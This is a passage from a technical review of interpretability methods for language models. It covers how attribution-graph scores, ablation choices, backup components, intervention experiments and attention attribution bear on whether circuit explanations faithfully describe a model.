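Removing the errors therefore raises the logit slightly, although they have 38% of the influence. If the edge from r2 to f2 were +3 instead of −3, removing the errors would lower the logit to about 5.5, but the graph scores would be the same because they discard the signs of the edges.

Tests of sufficiency and necessity are usually better evidence than traced influence for claims about what causes a behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features by strength, and the strongest require researchers to intervene on a feature and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

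### Backup components

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally do little to move the name to the output began to do so. The researchers called these Backup Name Mover Heads. They suggested, but had not tested, that the model learned them because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

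Backups explain why a component can have a lot of influence without being necessary. Niels and Iván describe a simple model in which component A does half of the work and B1 does the other half. B1 also suppresses a third component, B2, which can replace it. Each component would then have the following influence in a normal run and the following effect when ablated alone:

| Component | Share of influence | Performance lost |
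|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% |
| B1 | 50% | 0% |
| B2 | 0% | 0% |

Ablating B1 has no effect because B2 takes over, so someone who looked only at necessity would conclude that B1 doesn't matter. But B1 had half of the influence, and someone who looked only at that would expect the ablation to halve the performance. Only ablating B1 and B2 together shows that the model needs one of them.

The circuit of A and B1 is faithful but fails the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, because removing B1 damages the circuit but not the full model. Niels and Iván say there are arguments for and against requiring a circuit to include its backups. Leaving out B2 seems reasonable when explaining one particular answer, since B2 played no part in producing it. But predicting what the model will do after an intervention requires knowing about B2. An attribution graph suits the first purpose better, because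 it has nodes only for features that were active on the prompt. A high completeness score for the graph therefore doesn't rule out an inactive backup.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues describe backups as OR gates, where any one of several inputs is enough. They also define AND gates, which need every input, and ADDER gates, where each input contributes separately. To check these categories, they removed one or two edges into the same node of GPT-2 on the IOI task. Removing one edge had little effect on OR gates. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two did considerably more.

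The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one edge from each OR gate, because adding another would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. A search for small, faithful circuits will therefore tend to leave out backup edges.

The direction of the test also affects which gates researchers find. Most methods start with a normal run and insert activations from an altered prompt, which finds all the edges of AND gates but can miss those of OR gates. Starting with the altered prompt and restoring normal activations can instead miss edges of AND gates. Chen and colleagues combine the two directions to find both kinds of gate. They measure completeness by removing the whole circuit, as some other recent studies do, because testing too few subsets can give unreliable results.

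### The result depends on how one ablates

Ablation results are not a neutral standard for judging graph scores, because they depend heavily on the method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind every test:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads, neurons or features
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
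- which value to insert, such as zero, an average or the activation from another prompt
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair an altered one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

The IOI circuit's 87% depends on these choices. Miller and colleagues found much higher values when they ablated edges instead of nodes. When they ablated edges and used the token positions specified by the circuit, the median was well over 100%, so the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. This is worrying because, of the methods they tried, this one best matches the original hypothesis. Ablating at every token position gave lower values. Inserting activations from a single altered prompt instead of an average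 also gave lower values, although for edges that difference was not statistically significant.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 5 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 3 / 3.25, or 92%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gives (83% + 200%) / 2, or about 142%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher results with the second.

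An average can also hide large differences between prompts. On the IOI task, results for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore look faithful on average because prompts where it does too well offset those where it fails.

These differences arise partly because the choice of ablation helps determine which task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting that edge to zero removes this information and breaks the model, whereas inserting its activation from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation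 but not when activations are swapped between inputs. An earlier study had concluded that three circuit-finding algorithms failed on such models, but it had compared circuits found with one kind of ablation to a correct answer based on another. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind for both, all three algorithms found the correct circuit.

Graph scores avoid most of these choices because computing them involves no ablation, but they do have an implicit baseline of zero. An edge weight is how much the target's input would change if the source's contribution were zero and all other contributions were held fixed. The scores therefore include the full contribution of features that are always active on a type of prompt, such as the "maths context" features from the section on hand-picked circuits. A mean ablation over many addition problems would leave these features at their typical activation,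 so a circuit could omit them while losing little faithfulness, whereas omitting them from a subgraph lowers its graph scores.

### How benchmarks deal with this

One solution is for everyone to use the same method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *MIB*, a benchmark that gives each prompt a fixed counterfactual, an altered prompt that supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit. They chose this kind of ablation because it inserts only values that the model would actually produce. The circuit part of the benchmark covers four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic.

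Mueller and colleagues use the faithfulness ratio from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, but they test circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. They then summarize the resulting curve f(k), where k is the proportion of edges in the circuit, in two ways:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are both integrals from 0 to 1. CPR favors circuits that do the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures how far a circuit is from matching the model, so it penalizes a faithfulness of 1.3 as much as 0.7. CMD is the better choice for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. Both scores measure sufficiency, since neither tests the model without the circuit.

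Standardizing the method makes results from different papers easier to compare. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests an attribution method on Llama 3.1 and compares the method's CMD with values taken from the original benchmark paper. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a joint research challenge that also uses CPR and CMD. The graph scores don't have a shared standard like this.

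The two measures have their own weaknesses. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly identifying components that work against the answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 that lower the logit of the correct name. The method will include these components in small circuits, which then perform poorly and make CMD worse. The formulas also give each part of the size range equal weight, so circuits with less than 10% of the edges, the only ones small enough for a person to read, determine only about a tenth of the result.

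A fixed ablation method doesn't remove the dependence on prompts either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for IOI circuits in GPT-2 on one version of the task and tests them on others. With circuits limited to 5% of the edges, one set of results was:

| Found on | Tested on two people | Tested with filler | Tested on three people |
|---|---|---|---|
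| Two people | 0.07 | −0.41 | −0.62 |
| Filler | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Three people | −0.03 | −0.37 | −0.85 |

Six of the nine values are negative, including one for a circuit tested on the version it came from. The circuit found on sentences with filler did better on the two-person version than that version's own circuit. These results show that a faithfulness value needs a description of the prompts as well as the ablation. They come from one automatic search method at one circuit size, so IOI may still have a stable circuit.

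### Running the model without its errors

The replacement score is also easy to confuse with a stricter test by Ameisen and colleagues, which measures how often the replacement model and the original predict the same next token. This test is an ablation that keeps all the features and sets every error to zero at once, so it checks whether the whole set of features is sufficient to reproduce the original model's prediction.

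The replacement model built from the largest CLT for 18L agreed with 18L on 50% of the test tokens, as mentioned in the first section. The test included only difficult tokens that 18L had predicted correctly, so the replacement model got half of them right. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

The test is stricter than the replacement score because no error nodes correct the errors, which compound from layer to layer. These errors distort the transcoders' inputs in ways that were absent from their training. Attention isn't frozen either, so a distorted residual stream can make a head attend to the wrong word.

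Agreement is a coarse measure because it only checks whether the top token stays the same. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny change can swap them and count as a failure. A drop from 0.79 to 0.30 still counts as a success if the token stays on top. Agreement also can't show whether the replacement model reached its answer the same way as the original.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents store and retrieve facts, reports much higher agreement of 97.3% to 98.7% for PLTs on four Qwen-3 models. These figures can't be compared directly with the 50% for 18L, for two reasons.

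One difference is the choice of prompts. Mao and colleagues tested 50 prompts for each of three memory operations, so 98.7% corresponds to 148 out of 150 and 97.3% to 146. Each prompt ends just before the model fills in a value in a structured output. For one operation, that value is one of four commands: add, update, delete or none. Such tokens may be much easier to predict than the ones Ameisen and colleagues selected, and Mao and colleagues don't mention filtering out easy cases.

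The other reason is that it isn't clear which model they tested. They don't say whether the fidelity test left out the transcoders' errors or froze the attention patterns. The circuits in the same paper come from a local replacement model, which includes the errors and would match the original model except for rounding. They computed in a low-precision number format, so rounding alone might change the top token in a few cases where the leading tokens were nearly tied.

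This explanation is plausible because the remaining differences are so small. The average KL divergence between the two models' predictions was at most 0.0026, less than a hundredth of the 0.33 that Lindsey and colleagues measured for GPT-2 PLTs without error correction. That gap is surprisingly large for models in which transcoders replace all 28 to 40 MLPs, though easy prompts could account for some of it.

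Mao and colleagues found no detectable circuits for extracting or recalling facts in the smallest model, and they cite its 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. If they left the transcoders' errors out, this agreement is good evidence that the transcoders capture what the model needs on these prompts. If they added the errors back, even useless transcoders would have passed.

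## Do influential features in the graph matter when they are changed in the model?

Both scores depend on influence, which could rank features differently than an experiment that changes them. In the worked graph with eight nodes, f2 has an influence of 0.6 on the logit and f1 has 0.5. Suppose again that a feature's activation equals its input whenever that input is positive. Ablating f2 removes its contribution of 6 and lowers the logit from 10 to 4. Ablating f1 removes its direct contribution of 2 and also lowers the input of f2 from 4 to −1, which switches f2 off. The logit then falls from 10 to 2, so ablating f1 has the larger effect even though f1 has less influence.

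Finding out how often this happens in real models takes experiments. Ameisen and colleagues tested the method in three ways, and other researchers have since run their own interventions.

### How constrained patching works

Ameisen and colleagues change features with a procedure they call constrained patching. They run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns. They then choose a range of layers and change the feature's contribution to each MLP output in that range:

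y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (M − 1) × a × d(ℓ)

Here y(ℓ) is the recorded MLP output at layer ℓ, a is the feature's activation, and d(ℓ) is the vector the feature writes to that layer. Setting the multiplier M to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses its contribution. The changed outputs are then held fixed, and the model is run onward from the last layer in the range. Above the range, the model's own MLPs compute their outputs from the changed inputs, but the attention patterns stay as recorded.

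Holding the MLP outputs fixed avoids counting the same effect twice, which could happen with the simpler method of adding the feature's vectors at each layer while the model runs. Suppose a CLT feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the output of layer 3 depends on that of layer 2. Changing layer 2 then already changes layer 3, and adding the feature's vector at layer 3 would change it again.

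The disadvantage is that someone has to choose the range. A range that is too short misses part of what the feature writes, and one that is too long includes the layers that would have responded to the change. In one example, the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", and the features for "Analytics" act mostly through "say DAG" and similar features in layer 13 and above. If the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs are fixed and can't pass the change on.

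An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range after each change. It captures more of the feature's effect, but errors accumulate because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer the constrained version for checking graphs because it makes a more precise change.

### Some confirmations are nearly guaranteed

With attention frozen, a direct edge in the graph describes a fixed linear effect. In the earlier example, Texas features supply 5 of the 10 units of input to "say Austin", so ablating them should lower that input to 5 and reversing them should lower it to 0. An experiment will find almost exactly this, because it multiplies the same vectors by the same weights used to compute the edge. Ameisen and colleagues call such confirmations "nearly forced", and note that they are certain if the patched range ends at the layer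 where the target feature reads.

The effects further downstream are therefore the informative part of an experiment. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a token. Inhibiting A will inhibit B almost automatically, but whether C and the token are also affected depends on how the model's real MLPs respond, which the transcoders only approximate.

For the addition prompt 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the effect spread along the last-digit path to the features for a sum ending in 5, but left most of the other path intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the size of the sum but added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the final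 9 should give 92, since 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the division into two paths better than it supports any exact account of the digits.

Hanna and Ameisen measured features' indirect effects by blocking those effects. They gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to say "an" because it is going to say "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". Multiplying the "accountant" features by five made models much more likely to choose "an" on prompts they had got wrong, while multiplying random features did not help. Hanna and Ameisen then repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, so that the "accountant" features could affect the output only directly. The effects were much weaker, and the boost hurt as often as it helped. This is good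 evidence for the intermediate step in the graphs.

### Does influence predict the effect of an ablation?

In their first test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the model's output with and without the ablation. They compared three predictors of this divergence: the feature's influence on the logit, its direct edge to the logit, and its activation. Influence predicted it best, followed by the direct edge. This supports counting paths of several edges, which influence includes and the direct edge leaves out.

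The correlations use a logarithmic scale for both quantities, so they mostly test whether influence predicts the order of magnitude of a feature's effect. That is enough to justify pruning features with very little influence, but it doesn't show that a feature with an influence of 0.5 has exactly twice the effect of one with 0.25.

In the second test, which covered pairs of features, the researchers again ablated every feature on 20 prompts, this time patching the layer where the feature reads and the two layers above it. For each later feature, they measured the change in activation as a fraction of its original value and compared its size with the influence between the two features. The average Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs had high influence but no ablation effect, or the reverse.

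A correlation of 0.72 is fairly strong, but it combines pairs linked only by longer paths with pairs that have direct edges, whose effects are nearly guaranteed to match the graph. The test is also limited to features that were active before the ablation, because the calculation divides by the original activation. It leaves out features that become active as a result of the ablation, which have no nodes in attribution graphs.

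In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied graphs between sparse autoencoders at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. The autoencoders keep only the highest-scoring features, usually 16 at each position. Across five pairs of autoencoders, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases.

Suppose an autoencoder keeps only the two features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The top three scores are 10, 5.2 and 5.0, and an ablation lowers the second to 4.9. The graph predicts a small drop for the second feature, but that feature falls to zero and the third rises from zero to 5.0. In Li's main example, which used Pythia-70M, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 1 is as bad as predicting no change. When the active features were recalculated from the predicted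 change, the median error fell to 0.121.

When Li converted the predicted features back into activations, the uncorrected graph gave a better estimate than the corrected version of how an ablation changed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change than the model made. Many of the jumps therefore seem to come from the autoencoder's cutoff, and a graph that misses them can still predict the output reasonably well. Li tested the output on only one task and one pair of autoencoders, and it isn't clear how far the result applies to transcoders.

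### Perturbing the original and the local replacement model

The first two tests examine one feature at a time. For their third, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They made the same change to the residual stream in both models, at a single token position, and ran both forward with frozen attention patterns. At each later layer, they subtracted the activations of the undisturbed run. The resulting vector for each model represents the effect of the change at that layer.

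They tried three kinds of change. The first added a feature's encoder vector, to which the transcoder is especially sensitive. The second added a random direction, to which both models may hardly respond. The third changed a feature at an earlier layer, which they consider closest to normal use.

One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If p is the effect in the original model, q the effect in the local replacement model and r the length of q divided by the length of p, the two measures are related by

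error = |q − p|² / |p|² = 1 + r² − 2r × cosine

With r = 1 and a cosine of 0.8, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the reported figures fit effects of equal size that point about 37 degrees apart. They also fit r = 0.6, which would mean the replacement model's effect is too small. Both figures are approximate averages, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows that the models already differ noticeably after one layer.

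The differences compound over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually becomes less accurate, while its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization causes much of the error in size. The original model divides by a larger number when the residual stream grows, which limits the effect of the change, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the old value. They conclude that predictions are reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation and much worse many layers later.

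This matters most for the replacement score, which depends on whole paths. Even a CLT path of two or three edges can span many layers of the model.

### Better scores without better faithfulness

CLTs with more features get higher replacement and completeness scores. But in the perturbation test, Ameisen and colleagues found that the predicted direction of the effects was about equally accurate for CLTs of all sizes, with signs of a slight decline for the largest. Errors in the predicted magnitude of the effects were worse for larger CLTs.

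CLTs get much higher replacement scores than PLTs, yet Ameisen and colleagues found that the two had broadly similar cosine similarities in the perturbation test. The PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but the largest PLTs' errors then grew slightly faster.

So the two changes that raised the scores most did little or nothing to improve mechanistic faithfulness, as measured by this test. A higher score can still be useful, but these results are not evidence that the features interact more like the parts of the original model. The results come mainly from one small research model and one way of measuring faithfulness.

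*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found something similar in single layers of Gemma 3 models. It compared each transcoder's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input, with the real MLP's. In late layers, the cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower for all six Gemma Scope transcoders than for a selection of the MLP's own neurons. In the practical range of L0, transcoders from the same collection still had higher replacement scores than neurons. A transcoder can therefore match an MLP's output on a prompt more closely than selected neurons do, even if it responds less accurately to a change in the input.

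### Why features need a strong push

Setting a feature to zero often changes the model's answer very little. To get a visible effect, Ameisen and colleagues usually had to set features to the negative of their original activation, or to a larger negative multiple of it. When they added features from another prompt, they often used much higher activations than those features normally reach.

In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature, which promotes words with A as their second letter, had only a minor effect on "DAG", partly because this group contains one feature, whereas the "say D_" group contains six. The effect was clear with M = −5. A multiplier of M changes a feature's contribution by |M − 1| times its original value, which is six times for M = −5, twice for a reversal (M = −1), and once for an ablation (M = 0).

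Ameisen and colleagues explain this by saying that a feature can have the role shown in the graph even if the experiment changes only part of the mechanism. Several similar features often share one role, so changing some of them leaves the others working. Constrained patching also omits whatever the feature writes outside the chosen range of layers, and the error nodes may contain more of the same signal.

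Ablating a single feature in GPT-2 can have a small effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied sparse autoencoder features that respond to particular names in the indirect object task. Ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its preferred name was the answer, compared with a normal difference of 3.71. Even after ablating fifteen such features at once, the model was correct on 98% of prompts, but the features prefer different names, so probably only a few of the fifteen mattered for any one prompt.

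Steering a feature strongly is a reasonable way to find out what it does, but it is poor evidence of how much the feature contributed in the normal run. Influence is supposed to measure that contribution, so the ablations on 20 prompts are more relevant to the scores than most steering experiments. The case studies also favor the graph in some ways, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change several features together, check only whether the effects go in the expected direction, and report the range of layers with the largest effect. This may partly explain why their case studies look more successful than the perturbation test.

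### Interventions by other researchers

The largest independent experiment is by Birardi and Paulo, who ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They tried to make the model answer a question about one thing as if it were about another. For example, on a prompt about a city in Georgia, they would suppress the features for that city, its state and its capital, and amplify the matching features from the Dallas graph. The swap succeeded if the model answered "Austin". They let attention change, so the results weren't guaranteed the way direct effects are when attention is frozen.

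Across all pairs of states, 72.8% of the swaps succeeded. The rate was about 78% for the authors of books, 42% for the founders of companies and 19% for the first names of painters. To test whether the choice of features mattered, Birardi and Paulo also used random features, with the same number in each layer, and the features with the most influence in the graph. They compared all the methods on swaps from the other 49 states to Texas:

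| Features amplified from the Dallas graph | Answers changed to "Austin" |
|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by hand | 38 of 49 |
| Most influential features, about 100 | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

The result for random features shows that a large disturbance is not enough by itself to produce the answer. The result for the most influential features is more surprising, since together they had between about 1.1 and 2.9 times as much influence as the automatic groups. This is probably because influence includes everything that helped to produce "Austin", including features that are active for every question about a capital. Amplifying those features in a prompt about Georgia does not favour Texas. So even an accurate measure of what contributed to an answer can be a poor predictor of what would change it.

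The success rates also depend on a procedure that gave each swap many chances to work. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair, started with a multiplier of 20 and searched for a better one whenever a swap failed. They gave the random features a similar search, so the comparison is fair, but 72.8% is the share of swaps that worked with at least one setting. They also added the features' vectors at several layers as the model ran, a method that Ameisen and colleagues avoid because it can count effects twice.

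*CodeCircuit* offers much weaker evidence. Gemma-2-2B wrote a binary search with the line "high = mid", a mistake that can make the program run forever. The researchers used the attribution graph to identify one transcoder feature and set it to zero. The model then wrote "high = mid - 1" and finished the function correctly. This shows that the feature affected the mistake, but it is a single case study without a success rate or a comparison with random features, so readers can't tell how often the method works or whether ablating other features would also have fixed the bug.

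Its main results are about predicting whether code is correct. A classifier using statistics of the graphs identified incorrect lines of code with an AUROC of 79.9 for Python, 68.1 for Java and 72.2 for C++. This is the percentage of cases in which it ranks an incorrect line as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing would give 50. These results don't show whether the graphs themselves are correct, because a graph could describe exactly how the model made a mistake.

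### From single features to a whole-graph score

The tests on 20 prompts ablated only features, but the replacement score depends on the influence of the error nodes, so evidence that influence works for features may not apply to the scores. An error node could be tested in the same way, by subtracting its vector from the MLP output at one layer and position. If influence overstated or understated the effects of error nodes, the scores would be wrong even if influence ranked all the features correctly.

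The tests also compare features within one graph, whereas people use the scores to compare graphs. Influence might rank features equally well in a graph with a replacement score of 0.3 and in one with 0.8. The score would then measure how much of the computation the features cover, but it wouldn't help a reader decide which graph's claims an experiment is more likely to confirm.

No published study seems to have correlated replacement or completeness scores with the success of interventions across many graphs. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* comes close. It evaluates its graphs of conversations with both interventions and scores, but it uses the interventions to check the edge weights and the scores to measure how much of the computation the features explain.

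The swaps to Texas provide a very small comparison of this kind. The automatic subgraph for the Dallas prompt has a much higher replacement score than the hand-made one (0.53 against 0.30), but swaps using it succeeded on only two more states, too small a difference to favour either. The swaps also only partially test the hand-made subgraph, since Birardi and Paulo used it for the features they amplified but had to use automatic groups for the ones they suppressed.

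A proper study would need many more graphs. A correlation between score and intervention success would have to be above about 0.44 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 20 prompts, the number Ameisen and colleagues used for their ablations. With their set of 260 prompts, the threshold would be about 0.12. The study would also have to apply the same kind of perturbation to every graph and fix the strength and layers in advance. Otherwise, searching for the best setting could make interventions succeed even on graphs with low scores.

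## How can a high-scoring graph still misdescribe the model?

Error nodes capture only reconstruction errors, so both scores can stay high when a graph is wrong for another reason. Contributions can cancel in ways the formula doesn't account for, and the decisive step can happen in the attention patterns, which the graph holds constant. A transcoder can also reproduce the model's activations through a different computation, and people can misread what its features do.

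### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a logit gets +5 from one feature, −5 from another, and +1 from an error node, and both features get all their input from prompt tokens. The absolute values add up to 11, and the features supply 10 of that, so the replacement score is 0.91. Completeness is higher, at 0.95, because the features' own inputs contain no errors. But the two features cancel, so the logit's net input of 1 comes entirely from the error node.

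Cancellation can also lower the scores. If error nodes at two layers contributed +5 and −5 and a feature contributed +1, the replacement score would be 0.09, although the feature produced the whole net effect. Setting negative weights to zero, the alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, doesn't solve the problem. In the first example, it would still give a replacement score of 5/6, or 0.83.

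Counting both features in full can be reasonable, because they may represent evidence for and against an answer. On a slightly different prompt, one of them might be weaker and the other would decide the result. But 0.91 is not the share of the answer that the features produced.

Ablating one node at a time would make the misreading worse, because removing either feature changes the logit by 5, while removing the error node changes it by only 1. Only removing both features together exposes the problem, as with the cancelling components in the section on ablation.

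Another check, which doesn't require running the model again, is to divide the size of each important node's net input by the sum of its absolute inputs. The result here is 1/11, and a value this close to zero is a sign that large contributions cancel. Grouping features into a supernode can also hide opposite effects. Ameisen and colleagues generally group features only if their effects on later nodes have the same sign.

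### Attention patterns that the graph takes as given

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues report that this makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to "say Sally" features and to the logit. It shows that the model copied the name, but not why the model attended to "Sally" instead of some other word. Small models do this with induction heads, attention heads that attend to whatever followed the current token earlier in the text, as "Sally" followed the first "Aunt" here.

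The omission matters more in a multiple-choice question. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options (a) 1776, (b) 1945 and (c) 1865. The model answered "B", and the graph attributes this mainly to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The model must have recognized 1945 as the right year, but that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention to option B, so the graph leaves it out.

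Neither score falls in these cases, because attention weights enter the calculation as fixed numbers. A graph of a model with attention layers but no MLPs would have no error nodes, so both scores would be exactly 1. For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, that graph would contain only edges from tokens to the logit and would not show how induction works.

#### Adding attention to the graph

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to explain attention patterns. A head decides how much one position attends to another by computing a score from the residual streams at both positions. If each stream is a sum of feature vectors, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

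score = a₁b₁(u₁ᵀWv₁) + a₁b₂(u₁ᵀWv₂) + a₂b₁(u₂ᵀWv₁) + …

Here a and u are the activations and vectors of the features at the position that attends (the query side), b and v are those at the position it attends to (the key side), and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Further terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, so a reader looks at those with the largest terms.

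Readers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge of the graph. In a transcoder graph, an edge can span many layers and pass through a different head in each. With 16 heads per layer, a signal can cross each layer in at least 17 ways, counting the path that bypasses the heads, so five layers allow more than 1.4 million combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time.

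Two of the three methods tried, a transcoder-like replacement for attention layers and sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, accumulated errors from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The third, sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, was therefore chosen. With this method, edges through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge weight may describe only very small changes around the given prompt.

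Kamath and colleagues don't report replacement or completeness scores for these graphs, but attributions dominated by error nodes would produce low scores. Explaining attention can therefore make a graph more informative while lowering its scores, because the larger graph includes errors in a part of the computation that the original graph left unexplained.

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the new method found two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attend to the title before it, which gives the "Sally" token a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle. Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features only in the attention computation of 3% to 10% of the heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

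In the multiple-choice case, the relevant heads tend to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context calls for a choice between options. Interventions that moved these features from option B to another option supported this explanation. The explanation is still incomplete because error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens, which would show how the model recognized 1945 as correct.

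In a third example, the answer depends on which attention heads carry the graph's edges. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Haiku answers "Yes", and with "red" it answers "No". In both graphs, features on "banana" strongly activate the features that lead to the answer, and the differences between these inputs don't explain the different answers. But the edges run through different heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the color fits and another when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input that these heads use to compute attention, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

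The method doesn't yet automatically identify why a head ignored the other tokens, which matters because tokens compete for a head's attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* says that tools for explaining attention are still lacking, and proposes dividing the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts.

Someone with only an ordinary attribution graph can still check for this problem. They can repeat an intervention with attention free to change, to see whether the frozen patterns hid an important effect. For multiple-choice questions, they can also make a different option correct and see whether the graph contains anything that would predict the new answer.

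### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A CLT can remove steps that are not repetitions, as well as merging repeated features. In the PLT graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the Copenhagen features described earlier also activate a Denmark feature. Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the interactions also occur in the original model, which the PLT graph alone can't establish.

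In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues removed this uncertainty by building a tiny network whose mechanism they knew. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either +1 or −1, and determines whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

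ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The network needs two steps because i depends on the results of the first layer.

Lange and colleagues trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is true and wrote the final result directly, and the other four detected matching pairs. A PLT trained on the same network did learn a second-layer feature that reads e, f, g and h, because its first-layer features can't write to the second layer's output.

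Both transcoders reconstruct the network exactly, so the error nodes would be zero and both graphs would have replacement and completeness scores of 1. The scores can't distinguish the correct circuit from the wrong one, but an intervention can. Removing e, f, g and h before they reach the second layer makes the original network always output "false", while the CLT's version still outputs the right answer because it doesn't use them.

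Training favors the shortcut in a CLT because an active feature can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the four vectors joined together, which is √4 = 2. If four separate features each wrote one such vector, their lengths would add up to 4.

#### Evidence from language models

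Lange and colleagues also compared PLT and CLT graphs on the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B had memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. This looks like general grammar with some memorization added. In the CLT graph, which has no counterpart to the second group, the model seems to simply look up the memorized text.

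Suppressing the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that the CLT missed something real, but it doesn't settle which graph describes the memorized passage better, because nobody knows the true circuit. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use a lookup here and that the PLT may have added steps.

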